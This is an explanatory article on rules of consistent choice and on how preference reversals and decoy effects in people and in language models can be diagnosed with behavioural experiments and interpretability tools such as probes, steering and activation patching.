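# Inferring the Mechanisms Inside AI Systems from Anomalies in Their Choices

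## Rules of consistent choice and what can be seen inside a language model

A choice anomaly is a systematic violation of a rule that consistent choices would obey. Since the 1960s psychologists have treated such violations as evidence about how people decide. They could not observe the decision process, so they designed experiments, called behavioural diagnostics, in which rival accounts of the process predict different choices. Researchers are now trying the same reasoning on artificial neural networks, mainly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These networks also offer a second source of evidence, because anyone who has a network's weights, the numbers set by training, can record any intermediate quantity in its computation, change it and run the computation again.

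### Four rules on one menu

Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones. Pair A costs $120 and has a sound rating of 8 out of 10. Pair B costs $60 and has a rating of 6. A buyer has to trade money against sound, and the same buyer may go one way today and the other way next week, which is why most theories of choice work with probabilities. P(A | {A, B}) stands for the probability of picking A from a menu that holds A and B. Experimenters estimate it by giving a person the same menu many times, with other problems in between. (The headphone figures here are all hypothetical.)

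Now add a third pair, C, at $20 with a rating of 4. *Transitivity* is the rule that a buyer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A buyer could break it by paying for better sound whenever the extra cost stays under $80. That buyer takes A over B for an extra $60 and B over C for an extra $40, then takes C over A because $100 is too much. For choices that vary from one occasion to the next, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of research on human choice, distinguish a weak and a strong version of the rule. Both apply when P(A | {A, B}) and P(B | {B, C}) are at least 0.5. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires only that P(A | {A, C}) is at least 0.5 as well. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires

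P(A | {A, C}) ≥ max{P(A | {A, B}), P(B | {B, C})}.

If the buyer chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires the buyer to choose A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 55% would violate SST but still satisfy the weak version.

Put A′ in C's place: the same headphones as A, in another colour. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the rule that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available:

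P(A | {A, B}) / P(B | {A, B}) = P(A | S) / P(B | S), for every menu S that contains both.

Suppose buyers choose A over B 60% of the time when those are the only two options. When A′ is added, buyers who want good sound split evenly between the two colours, so A and A′ get 30% each and B keeps its 40%. The odds of A against B drop from 3:2 to 3:4. The economist Gérard Debreu made the same point in 1960 with two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy quartet. Psychologists often test a looser form of IIA that constrains only the order of the probabilities. If A is chosen over C at least as often as B is, then A must also be chosen over any other option at least as often as B is. Rieskamp and colleagues report that Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that this looser form holds exactly when SST holds.

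Next let the third pair be D, at $140 with a rating of 8. D costs more than A and sounds no better, but it does sound better than B. *Regularity* is the rule that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing an existing one. For any menu Y inside a larger menu X,

P(A | Y) ≥ P(A | X).

If adding D to the menu raises A's share from 50% to 60%, the choices violate regularity. D is then a decoy, and decoy effects are among the best-documented anomalies in human choice.

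The fourth rule concerns how the question is asked, not which options are on the menu. The psychologists Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman define *procedure invariance* as the requirement that strategically equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. Let M(A) be the lowest price at which an owner of A would sell it. Under this rule, a person should prefer A to B in a direct choice exactly when M(A) > M(B). Someone who picks B over A but would demand more money for A has made a preference reversal.

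### Which mechanisms a violation excludes

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that gives each option a fixed positive strength v and sets its probability to its share of the total strength on the menu:

P(i | S) = v(i) / Σ v(j), where the sum runs over every option j in S.

The probability of choosing an option is its value v divided by the sum of the values of all available options. The ratio of A's probability to B's is therefore v(A)/v(B), whatever the other options are, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Adding an option enlarges the sum, so A's probability can only fall, which gives regularity. The formula also implies strong stochastic transitivity (SST). If v(A) ≥ v(B) ≥ v(C), A is chosen over C at least as often as A is chosen over B, because C's value is no higher than B's, and at least as often as B is chosen over C, because A's value is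 no lower than B's.

A *random utility model* has a different source of variability. Each option has a score u, chance adds noise e, and the buyer takes the highest total:

P(i | S) = the probability that u(i) + e(i) is larger than u(j) + e(j) for every other j in S.

Every such model obeys regularity if the joint distribution of the totals stays the same from menu to menu. Whenever A has the highest total among three pairs, it also has the highest total among any two of them that include it, so it cannot be chosen more often from the larger menu.

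Whether IIA holds depends on the noise. If the noise is independent across options and follows an extreme value distribution, the model becomes the multinomial logit, P(i | S) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)). This is Luce's rule with v = exp(u), so it has all the properties of Luce's rule, including IIA. If the noise terms for A and A′ instead rise and fall together, as they would if the buyer cared about sound more on some days than on others, A′ takes its share mostly from A. IIA then fails, but regularity still holds.

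Some random utility models even permit cycles. Suppose a buyer ranks three options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. The buyer then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each on two-thirds of days. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though the buyer's ranking is transitive every day.

A pattern of choices can count against a mechanism that nobody has observed. A reliable decoy effect rules out every random utility model with a fixed joint distribution, because all of them obey regularity. A violation of IIA rules out much less. Choices that satisfy regularity don't rule out a process that compares options with one another, since such a process might happen to satisfy regularity on the menus an experimenter tried. Procedure invariance needs separate treatment because neither Luce's rule nor a random utility model covers pricing without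 the added assumption that the same scores produce both the choice and the price. A preference reversal counts against the combination of the model and that assumption.

What remains after a decoy effect is the large family of mechanisms in which an option's score depends on the menu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, a paper on neural networks that predict human choices, build on a formula of this kind from the economist Daniel McFadden, the universal logit:

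P(j | S) = exp(u(j, S)) / Σ exp(u(k, S)).

The only change from the multinomial logit is that the score u(j, S) may differ from menu to menu. This lets the model fit any data exactly, because each score can be set to the logarithm of the observed probability. The claim that scores depend on the menu is therefore barely a hypothesis until someone specifies how. Zhang and colleagues split each score into a baseline, a contribution from each other option, a contribution from each pair of other options, and so on for larger groups. A decoy effect is then a positive contribution from D to the score of A.

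| Model | SST | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule, multinomial logit | must obey | must obey | must obey |
| Random utility with any fixed joint distribution | may violate | may violate | must obey |
| Universal logit | may violate | may violate | may violate |

### How a transformer arrives at a choice

Most large language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. When a transformer is given the headphone menu as a prompt, with an instruction to answer "A" or "B", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then converts each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. These vectors are the starting values of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

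A typical layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to average vectors derived from the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each position's vector separately and adds its output to that vector. Large models stack dozens of such layers.

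In the usual language model design, information flows only forward through the text. If a menu describes option A first and the decoy D last, the vectors at A's description are therefore the same with or without D, as long as the text before them is the same. Any effect of D on the chance that the model chooses A must arise at a later position, where information about both options is available.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The products are the *logits*, written z(i), the scores for each possible next token. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

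P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. The software then samples a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If the model answers immediately, its choice depends on the logits of "A" and "B", so a researcher can get the choice probability from a single run, where a psychologist would need many trials. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of the input, and the final logits depend on it.

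The softmax has the same form as the multinomial logit, and sampling from it is mathematically equivalent to adding independent extreme-value noise to every logit and taking the largest total. A language model still need not obey IIA or regularity, because the softmax guarantees them only when the scores stay fixed as the menu changes. The model computes its logits from the whole prompt, including any decoy, so the scores can change with the menu. This makes the output step a universal logit, which does not constrain how choice probabilities vary across menus. If a model's choices do follow Luce's rule across menus, the reason must lie in the earlier layers.

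### Reading and altering the computation

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. A *linear probe* tests whether they contain a particular quantity, such as the price of pair A. A researcher runs many menus through the network, records the residual-stream vector x at one layer and position, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b predicts the price. If the prediction also works on menus outside the fitting set, the activations contain the price in a form that a weighted sum can recover, though the network may not use it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare this to neuroscience, where a match between brain activity and some variable is a first step and only an intervention can establish a causal role.

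*Steering* is one such intervention. The researcher picks a vector d, replaces x with x + αd, where the number α sets the strength, and sees how the output changes. The vector might be the weights of a probe, or the average difference between activations on prompts about expensive goods and prompts about cheap ones. If choices shift towards the cheaper pair as α grows, the direction influences the output. This doesn't establish that the network relied on that direction in the unaltered run, because a large added vector can push activations into a range that no ordinary prompt produces.

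*Activation patching* uses values that the network itself computed. It takes two prompts that differ in one respect: a menu with the decoy D, and a control menu of the same length whose third pair is too poor a match for A to act as a decoy. The researcher records the activations from the decoy run, then runs the control prompt and overwrites the activations at one location with the recorded ones. The usual measure is the logit difference, z(A) − z(B), and the share of the decoy's effect that the swap carries over is

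(patched − control) / (decoy − control).

A value near 1 means that the swap at this location is enough to produce nearly all of the difference between the two runs. Repeating the swap across layers and positions maps which locations carry the decoy's influence. The map covers only what differs between the prompts, so it omits any component that behaves the same way in both runs, even an important one.

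A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. To test a candidate circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it, often by fixing the other components at their average output, and check whether the behaviour remains. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on the prompts tested. Another subset might also be sufficient, which is one of several reasons why internal evidence can fail to settle which mechanism produces the behaviour. A much-studied component of circuits is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

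### The case for borrowing from psychology

Ku and colleagues argue that methods psychologists developed because they could not look inside the mind are still useful for networks whose activations can be inspected. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how physical parts carry them out. For example, two headphone buyers might always choose A, even though one adds up a total score for each pair and the other compares sound first and looks at price only to break ties. A complete record of their neurons would contain this difference in algorithm, but it would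 be hard to find there, just as it would be in a network's billions of weights.

Rules of choice enter at Marr's computational level, which he illustrated with a cash register. Customers expect the total not to depend on the order in which items go through, and that expectation corresponds to an axiom of arithmetic. Transitivity and IIA can serve as axioms for choice in the same way. Ku and colleagues argue that departures from these axioms need explaining at the levels below, and that the form of a departure can suggest an algorithm. In perception, for example, a system that processes several objects in parallel, using features they share, should confuse similar objects more often than dissimilar ones, so the pattern of its mistakes is evidence about its representations. Circuit analysis can then look for the suggested algorithm.

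There is also a practical reason to study behaviour. Many leading models are closed, meaning that outsiders can send prompts and receive answers but cannot see the weights. Outsiders can study these models only through their behaviour, as psychologists studied people before brain recording. Language models are also convenient subjects because a researcher can change one word of a menu and ask again without the model remembering the first attempt, unless the earlier exchange is in the prompt. People who see a menu twice may remember their first answer.

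Some of the difficulties are specific to neural networks. Training on next-token prediction makes a model's answers sensitive to how common a string of text is, even in tasks where that should be irrelevant, so a preference for headphones A over headphones B might reflect only the letters. This is easy to check by swapping the labels. Ku and colleagues also concede that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks, and that a model may fail a test because of how the question is phrased, even if it has the underlying ability. Human-like choices are harder to interpret because language models learn from text that people wrote, including a great deal about shopping and some about the psychology of choice. A model that reproduces a human anomaly could have developed a similar decision process or learned what people tend to say, and its choices may look the same in both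 cases.

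## Diagnosing the cause of a preference reversal

When a person's choices and prices disagree, the person may have no consistent ranking of the options, or may have one that the pricing question distorts. A preference reversal alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In 1990 Tversky and colleagues published an experiment designed to separate the two. Economists have since disputed its method, for reasons that also apply to experiments on language models.

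### Five judgements about two bets

Bet H offers a high probability (28/36) of winning $10, and bet L offers a low probability (3/36) of winning $100. Their average payoffs are close, at $7.78 for H and $8.33 for L. When people choose between bets like these, most take H. When they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most ask more for L. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, recount that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove or at least shrink it. It persisted when they tried this in 1979.

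A selling price is meant to be the sum that the seller finds as good as the bet. Suppose a subject chooses H over L but asks $15 for L and $6 for H. If both prices are accurate, the subject finds L as good as $15, prefers $15 to $6, and finds $6 as good as H, yet chose H over L. These preferences form a cycle, so the reversal looks like a failure of transitivity. But this argument depends on the prices being accurate, and Tversky and colleagues checked them by adding a sure sum of money, X. Each subject made three choices (H or L, H or X, L or X) and named two selling prices, M(H) and M(L).

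The diagnosis uses only reversals in which X falls between the two prices, so that M(L) > X > M(H). With X = $8, the hypothetical subject qualifies. Her prices imply that she would take L over $8, and $8 over H. Suppose she takes the $8 both times. Her three choices then fit a single ranking, with $8 first, H second and L last. Her $6 price for H fits this ranking, but her $15 price for L does not, because she chose $8 over L. Under the scheme, this means she overpriced L.

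If she had taken L over $8 and $8 over H, both prices would have agreed with her choices, but the choices would have formed a cycle because she also took H over L. Either of the other two combinations would mean that she had priced H too low, and one of them would mean that she had also priced L too high.

The experiment used 18 triples of H, L and X, and 179 people gave complete answers. They chose H in 74% of cases but priced it above L in only 34%. Standard reversals, in which a person chooses H but asks more for L, made up 45% of cases, and the opposite kind made up 4%. A second study replaced risk with delay, using a larger, later payment in place of L and a smaller, sooner one in place of H. The hypothetical payments ranged from $1,525 in six months to $3,550 in ten years, and subjects named the immediate cash sum they would accept for each. The table gives the four patterns for both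 studies. The shares for delayed payments come from counts reprinted in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022).

| L or X? | H or X? | Diagnosis | Bets | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | X | Intransitive choices | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| X | X | Price for L too high | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| L | H | Price for H too low | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| X | H | Both | 18.4% | 18.3% |

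The payment rule addressed another possible cause of the reversals, the procedure usually used to encourage honest prices. In that procedure, experimenters draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least as high as the stated price. Stating an honest price is then the best strategy only for people who satisfy a further axiom of expected utility theory, called independence. Tversky and colleagues instead picked a pair of bets at random and let the subject play either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, with equal chances. The reversals remained. Loomes and Pogrebna point out that only the order of the two prices affects the payment under this rule, so subjects had no incentive to get the amounts right. This matters because the diagnosis compares those amounts with X.

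### Scale compatibility

Tversky and colleagues attributed the overpricing to *scale compatibility*, the idea that a feature of an option carries more weight in a judgement when it is on the same scale as the answer. Selling prices and payoffs are both in dollars, so payoffs matter more in pricing than in choosing. This raises the price of L the most because L has the larger payoff. Scale compatibility also implies that people asked to price delayed payments in cash should favour the larger sum, and they did.

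The shift in weight can be small, as a simple formula illustrates. Let a bet's worth be its probability multiplied by its payoff raised to a power θ, so that a higher θ gives payoffs more weight. L is worth more than H when 3 × 100^θ > 28 × 10^θ, or when θ is above about 0.97. Suppose θ is 0.9 when a person chooses and 1.1 when the same person names a price. When choosing, the person values H at a sure $7.56 and L at a sure $6.32, and so takes H. When pricing, the person states $7.96 for H and $10.45 for L. With X = $8, this person takes the $8 over either bet, which is the most common pattern in the table.

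Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested a different process in 1971. A seller might start from L's highest payoff, $100, and adjust downwards for the chance of winning nothing, but stop too soon. The seller would then also overprice L. The five judgements show which answer is faulty, but not whether it came from too small an adjustment or a change in weights.

One way to test the role of the units is to change them. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) had 60 people make 90 decisions each. In one task, subjects owned a bet and named a selling price. In another, they owned a sum of cash and named the chance of winning at which they would swap it for a bet. Standard reversals fell from 45% of possible cases with prices to 17% with probabilities. The opposite kind rose from 3% to 10%, although in the probability task each pair of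 bets could show only one of the two kinds. Scale compatibility predicts the drop in standard reversals. But the new task also changed the direction of trade, from selling a bet to acquiring one, so the change in units may not explain the whole drop.

Stated probabilities produced fewer reversals than stated prices, but they more often broke another rule of rational choice, that a bet with the same prize and a better chance of winning should get the higher valuation. Collins and James conclude that a valuation task can reduce reversals merely by resembling the choice task more closely.

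### Random variation as a rival explanation

Collins and James also ran the probability task because random variation in answers can produce reversals in people whose underlying preferences are stable. They tested a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy in which choices and valuations are both partly random and the units of the answer have no effect. When fitted to each subject, the model predicted standard reversals in 23% of cases and opposite reversals in 10% for the probability task, fairly close to the observed 17% and 10%. For prices, it predicted about 20% of each kind, but the observed rates were 45% and 3%. Random variation could therefore account for most of the reversals that remained after the change of units, but it could not explain why reversals between choices and prices run so strongly in one direction.

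In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granic and Wagner (2016) similarly separate the effects of random error and bias in pricing. In their model, choices follow a person's true valuations, while each stated price is the true valuation plus a random error. Errors that average zero would produce equal numbers of both kinds of reversal, but a positive average error for L makes the standard kind more common.

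Response times, which the five judgements don't measure, provide another test of the model. A modest pricing error can reverse the order of two bets only when their true values are close, and people take longer over close choices. Choices involved in a reversal should therefore be slow, and in the experiments they were. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had subjects rank the bets, with no mention of prices, standard reversals became rare, but the choices involved in the remaining ones were still slow. This supports separating error, which makes reversals possible, from overpricing, which determines their direction.

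Random variation is a problem for the five judgements as well, because it can produce apparent cycles. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people with identical preferences. Each chooses between H and L at random, with equal odds, and finds both exactly as good as a certain sum of money, so their preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The experimenter happens to set X a little above that sum. Choices involving L vary more, so people take L over X 27% of the time but H over X only 7% of the time. The chance of the cycle that matches a standard reversal (L over X, X over H, H over L) is

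0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.126,

and the chance of the opposite cycle (H over X, X over L, L over H) is

0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026.

About 13 people show one cycle and about 3 show the other, so a standard statistical test would wrongly indicate systematic intransitivity. The scheme can also miss real cycles, because a person with one shows it only if X falls in the narrow range between the sums at which that person would switch away from H and from L.

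The remedy is to repeat the choices over a range of sums. Loomes and Pogrebna asked 101 people to choose between bets and sure amounts. The bets were a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40, and each was paired four times with each of nine sure amounts from £4 to £12. The sure amount at which a person takes the bet half the time is the price inferred from their choices. Participants took the safer bet in 83% of direct choices between the two bets, and its median inferred price was also higher, at a little over £9 against £7. Only 10 of the 101 people showed a strict reversal between direct choices and inferred prices. When people stated prices directly, the usual strong pattern of reversals returned. This broadly supports the 1990 diagnosis for bets, that choices are mostly transitive and pricing causes the reversals. However, people overpriced both bets, whereas the 1990 scheme had found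 a mixture of overpricing and underpricing.

### Delayed payments and hidden cycles

Li and Loomes applied the same method to delayed payments and got a different result. They took one pair of payments from the 1990 study and changed the currency to pounds, so the options were £1,600 in a year and a half or £2,500 in five years. Participants chose between the two four times. They also chose between each payment and each of eleven immediate sums from £400 to £1,400, four times each, and used a slider to state each payment's cash value directly. The payments were hypothetical.

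Of the 102 people in the main analysis, 70 chose the sooner payment more often than not. When people stated values directly, 47 showed a standard reversal and one showed the opposite. When values were inferred entirely from choices, the figures were still 38 and 2, and they were 29 and 1 even when Li and Loomes treated differences of £25 or less as indifference. Pricing can't explain the reversals found from choices alone, because nobody named a price. The people who showed the standard reversal there violated weak stochastic transitivity, because they preferred the sooner payment in a direct comparison but the later payment when each was compared with cash.

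Preference reversals are well established for both risk and delay. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), for example, found that direct choices favoured low-risk and low-delay options, while average cash valuations favoured high-risk and high-delay ones. The causes of the two kinds of reversal seem to differ, but the 1990 scheme gave nearly the same diagnosis for both, with intransitivity accounting for 10% of reversals for bets and 15% for delayed payments.

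Li and Loomes explain how the scheme could have missed the cycles. A person might prefer the sooner payment in a direct choice, but value the later payment at £925 and the sooner one at £875 when choosing between each payment and cash. When asked for prices, this person overstates both, giving £1,250 for the later payment and £1,150 for the sooner one. The scheme covers the case only if X lies between the stated prices, say at £1,200. The person takes £1,200 over either payment, so the case is classified as overpricing of the later payment alone. With X at £900, the same person's choices would form a cycle, with the later payment chosen over the cash, the cash over the sooner payment, and the sooner payment over the later one.

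The scheme cannot detect overpricing of the sooner payment. It includes only cases in which that payment's price is below X, so a conflict can arise only when the payment is chosen over X, which indicates that its price is too low. Similarly, in the θ example above, H's price of $7.96 is 40 cents more than its worth in choices, but the scheme attributes the reversal to L alone. The condition on X also excluded just under half of the reversals between bets and almost two-thirds of those between delayed payments.

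Even the term "overpricing" assumes that choices are the correct standard. Li and Loomes converted their averages into annual interest rates. Stated prices implied rates of about 11% for the later payment and 18% for the sooner one. Choices implied 23% and 49%, which are high compared with ordinary borrowing and saving rates, so the choices could be the distorted answers. Behaviour alone shows that the two procedures disagree, but determining which is wrong requires an outside standard.

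### How much noise could explain

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, ask what stable preferences would predict if people make random errors and differ from one another. Their basic condition requires only that a person who is more likely than not to choose H is also more likely than not to price H higher. The two probabilities need not be equal.

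The totals from the 1990 experiment can satisfy this condition. Suppose half the subjects always choose H and price it higher 55% of the time, while the other half choose H 48% of the time and price it higher 13% of the time. Each subject then usually favours the same bet under both methods. Yet on average people choose H 74% of the time and price it higher 34% of the time, as in the experiment. If errors in choosing and pricing are independent, this population produces 43% standard reversals and 3% of the opposite kind, against the observed 45% and 4%. The population is contrived, and the calculation doesn't account for the answers about X, but it shows that the totals alone can't establish that any subject's preference changes with the method.

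O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the results of 323 earlier experiments with the range that stable preferences allow. Under their strictest assumptions, 45% fell outside that range, but only 20% did so by a statistically significant margin. In a second set of 424 experiments, the figures were 23% and 12%.

The second set recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a sharper test. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Surprisingly, choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half. They were more cautious when the alternative to a sure sum was a bet with two outcomes, and less cautious when the bet had three. A rejection might also mean that the assumption about normal distributions is wrong. Inferring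 a mechanism from reversals therefore requires an assumption about noise, and a different assumption can change the diagnosis.

### Prices and comparisons in language models

Language models make part of this problem easier, since the logits give the exact probability of a one-token choice. Prices take more work if they span several tokens, but a researcher can sample hundreds of them from the same prompt. Response times don't help, because a model that answers immediately does essentially the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one.

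Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran the published experiment closest to the human ones. They gave six models a written description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotels. In one, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

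Suppose we apply the test to the headphones from the previous section, and the model answers that a buyer would pay up to $150 for pair A and $100 for pair B. The shop charges $120 for A and $60 for B, so the buyer gains $30 from A and $40 from B. If asked directly how much the price of B could rise before the buyer became indifferent, the model should answer $10. An answer of $25 would be inconsistent but still favour B, while an answer of minus $5 would favour A and so be a reversal.

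Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers. They also checked the direct comparisons against one another, since the change from A to B plus the change from B to C should equal the change from A to C. The table shows the share of tests in which the two estimates differed by more than sampling error could explain, and the share in which answers to the two question types clearly favoured opposite offers.

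| Model | Item prices disagree with direct comparison | Clear reversal between them | Direct comparisons disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 12.5% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2% | 6% |

Qwen's low rates probably reflect noisier answers more than greater consistency. When Ford and colleagues fitted the best single set of item values to each model's answers, Qwen had the largest remaining error for hotels, at 45% of the typical price, compared with 19% to 36% for the other models. The error for flights and apartments was 6% or less for every model, but the three sets of questions differed in structure, so the gap may not be due to hotels themselves.

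These models violate procedure invariance, and averaging over repeated answers makes random variation an unlikely cause. Scale compatibility is not an obvious explanation either, because both answers are in dollars. The experiment has no equivalent of X and no plain choice between two offers, so it can't separate mispricing from intransitivity. But disagreement among the direct comparisons suggests that item prices are not the only problem. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences from a description, which may involve different processes from choosing for themselves.

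The format of the question can also change how decisively a model chooses. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, gave six models four variations of a prompt, including a different layout and an instruction to reason before answering. The models kept leaning the same way, but they chose more or less decisively depending on the format, which changed the dollar values inferred from their choices. Two sets of inferred prices could therefore differ because of the format, even if the model ranks the options the same way.

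### Forced answers and stated principles

Human subjects in the delay experiment could mark a choice as "definite" or "probable", and they marked more than half of their direct choices between the two payments as probable. Experiments on models usually force a choice between two answers, which hides this difference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much it matters in 24 models. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They also inferred a ranking of the same values from the model's decisions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They measured agreement between the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

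The correlation varied widely between models when every question forced a choice. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions and excluded those answers from the ranking. The correlation rose markedly, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because few decisive answers remained. Some models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma.

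The models always gave their most probable answer, so sampling noise did not cause the inconsistency. Much of the apparent inconsistency seems to have come from forcing the models to answer when they had only a weak preference or none. But the improvement is partly due to selection, since dropping the weakest comparisons would raise agreement between almost any two noisy rankings. The improvement also doesn't show whether the models use the same internal values to answer the abstract questions and the dilemmas.

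In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared general principles with concrete decisions in GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several scenarios, and measured how much the probability of following a principle changed between the general question and its scenarios. The average change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model infers from the context which principle should apply, and they leave the internal mechanism to other research.

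Many of these shifts are not preference reversals, because the questions are not equivalent. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in the scenario a self-driving car swerves into two people to save five. Someone could consistently accept the first trade and refuse the second. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model plays "Peter" and says which of two women he likes. The first answer is a belief about people in general and the second is one character's choice, so procedure invariance doesn't require them to match.

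### Running the diagnosis on a model

No published study appears to have run the full five-judgement design on a language model, or to have looked inside one for separate pricing and choosing computations. Such a study could avoid most of the weaknesses of the 1990 version. The researcher would ask the model to choose between H and L, then between each bet and every whole-dollar sum from, for example, $1 to $20, and read the choice probabilities from the logits. A bet's inferred price is the sum at which the model takes the bet half the time. The researcher would also ask for each bet's selling price in a separate prompt and compare the distribution of answers with the inferred price. This would show whether the model overprices either bet, without needing X to fall in a particular range.

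If the inferred prices ranked H above L, in line with direct choices, while the stated prices ranked L higher, the model would have a consistent scale for its choices, which the pricing question distorts. Scale compatibility then predicts that patching in activations from a run where L pays $80 will have a larger effect, relative to patching in a different probability, on stated prices than on choices. If the stated price instead moves towards any large number in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, the model is more likely anchoring on the number itself.

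Another test is to vary whether the question comes before or after the bets. If every prompt describes both bets first and then asks for a choice or a price, the activations over the descriptions are identical for both questions, because information flows only forward. Any reversal must then come from how the model uses those activations at later positions. If the reversal appears only when the question comes first, the question is probably changing how the model represents the bets.

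The inferred prices might instead rank L above H even though the model chooses H over L directly. The model's choices would then be intransitive, and pricing would not explain the reversal, just as it did not for many of the people in the delay experiment. A probe trained on choices between bets and cash to read a bet's worth from the model's activations should then fail to predict choices between the two bets. If reversals occur only among sampled answers, and the most probable answers are all consistent, random variation is enough to explain them.

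Consistent answers would be harder to interpret. They could come from one valuation that serves both tasks, or from two separate computations that training has made agree. Steering could help distinguish these cases. If adding a vector that raises the value of L changes both the price the model gives L and the chance that it chooses L, the two tasks probably share a valuation at that point in the network. If only the price changes, they probably don't. In any design, the researcher should use new bets, because the model's training data may include the original bets and the answers people usually give.

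## How human context effects led to models of the decision process

Unlike preference reversals, which appear when an experimenter changes the question, context effects appear when the question stays the same but the available options change. Psychologists have concentrated on three of them, similarity, attraction and compromise, because they had trouble finding a single decision process that produces all three. The search led to detailed models of how people compare options, and to a long argument over which model is right.

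### Where the third option lies

Headphones can be plotted on a graph with price on one axis and sound quality on the other. Headphones A cost $120 and have a quality rating of 8, while headphones B cost $60 and have a rating of 6. A buyer who values each rating point at $30 is indifferent between them and finds every other pair on the straight line through A and B just as good. Each context effect comes from adding a third pair at a different point on the graph.

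| Effect | Third pair | Its position | Result | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | S: $126, rating 8.2 | On the line, close to A | A loses more of its share than B does | IIA |
| Attraction | D: $140, rating 8 | Off the line, worse than A but not worse than B on both attributes | A gains on B | IIA, and regularity if A's own share rises |
| Compromise | K: $180, rating 10 | On the line, beyond A | A, now in the middle, gains on B | IIA |

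In 1972 Tversky reported the similarity effect, in which S takes its share mainly from A, the option it resembles, as the recoloured headphones did in the first section. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect. They asked people to choose between products such as beers, cars and restaurants, and two weeks later 93 of those people chose again with a decoy on each menu. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) report in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that the share rose by nine percentage points for the option that dominated the decoy, meaning it was better in some respect and worse in none. Itamar Simonson added the compromise effect in 1989. In its purest form, people are indifferent between any two of three options but choose the middle one most often when they see all three.

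Random utility models with a fixed joint distribution can violate IIA but not regularity, so only the attraction effect, which violates regularity, rules them all out. They can make a middle option the most frequently chosen if the total utilities of the two extremes rise and fall together, although that is an odd assumption for options with opposite strengths.

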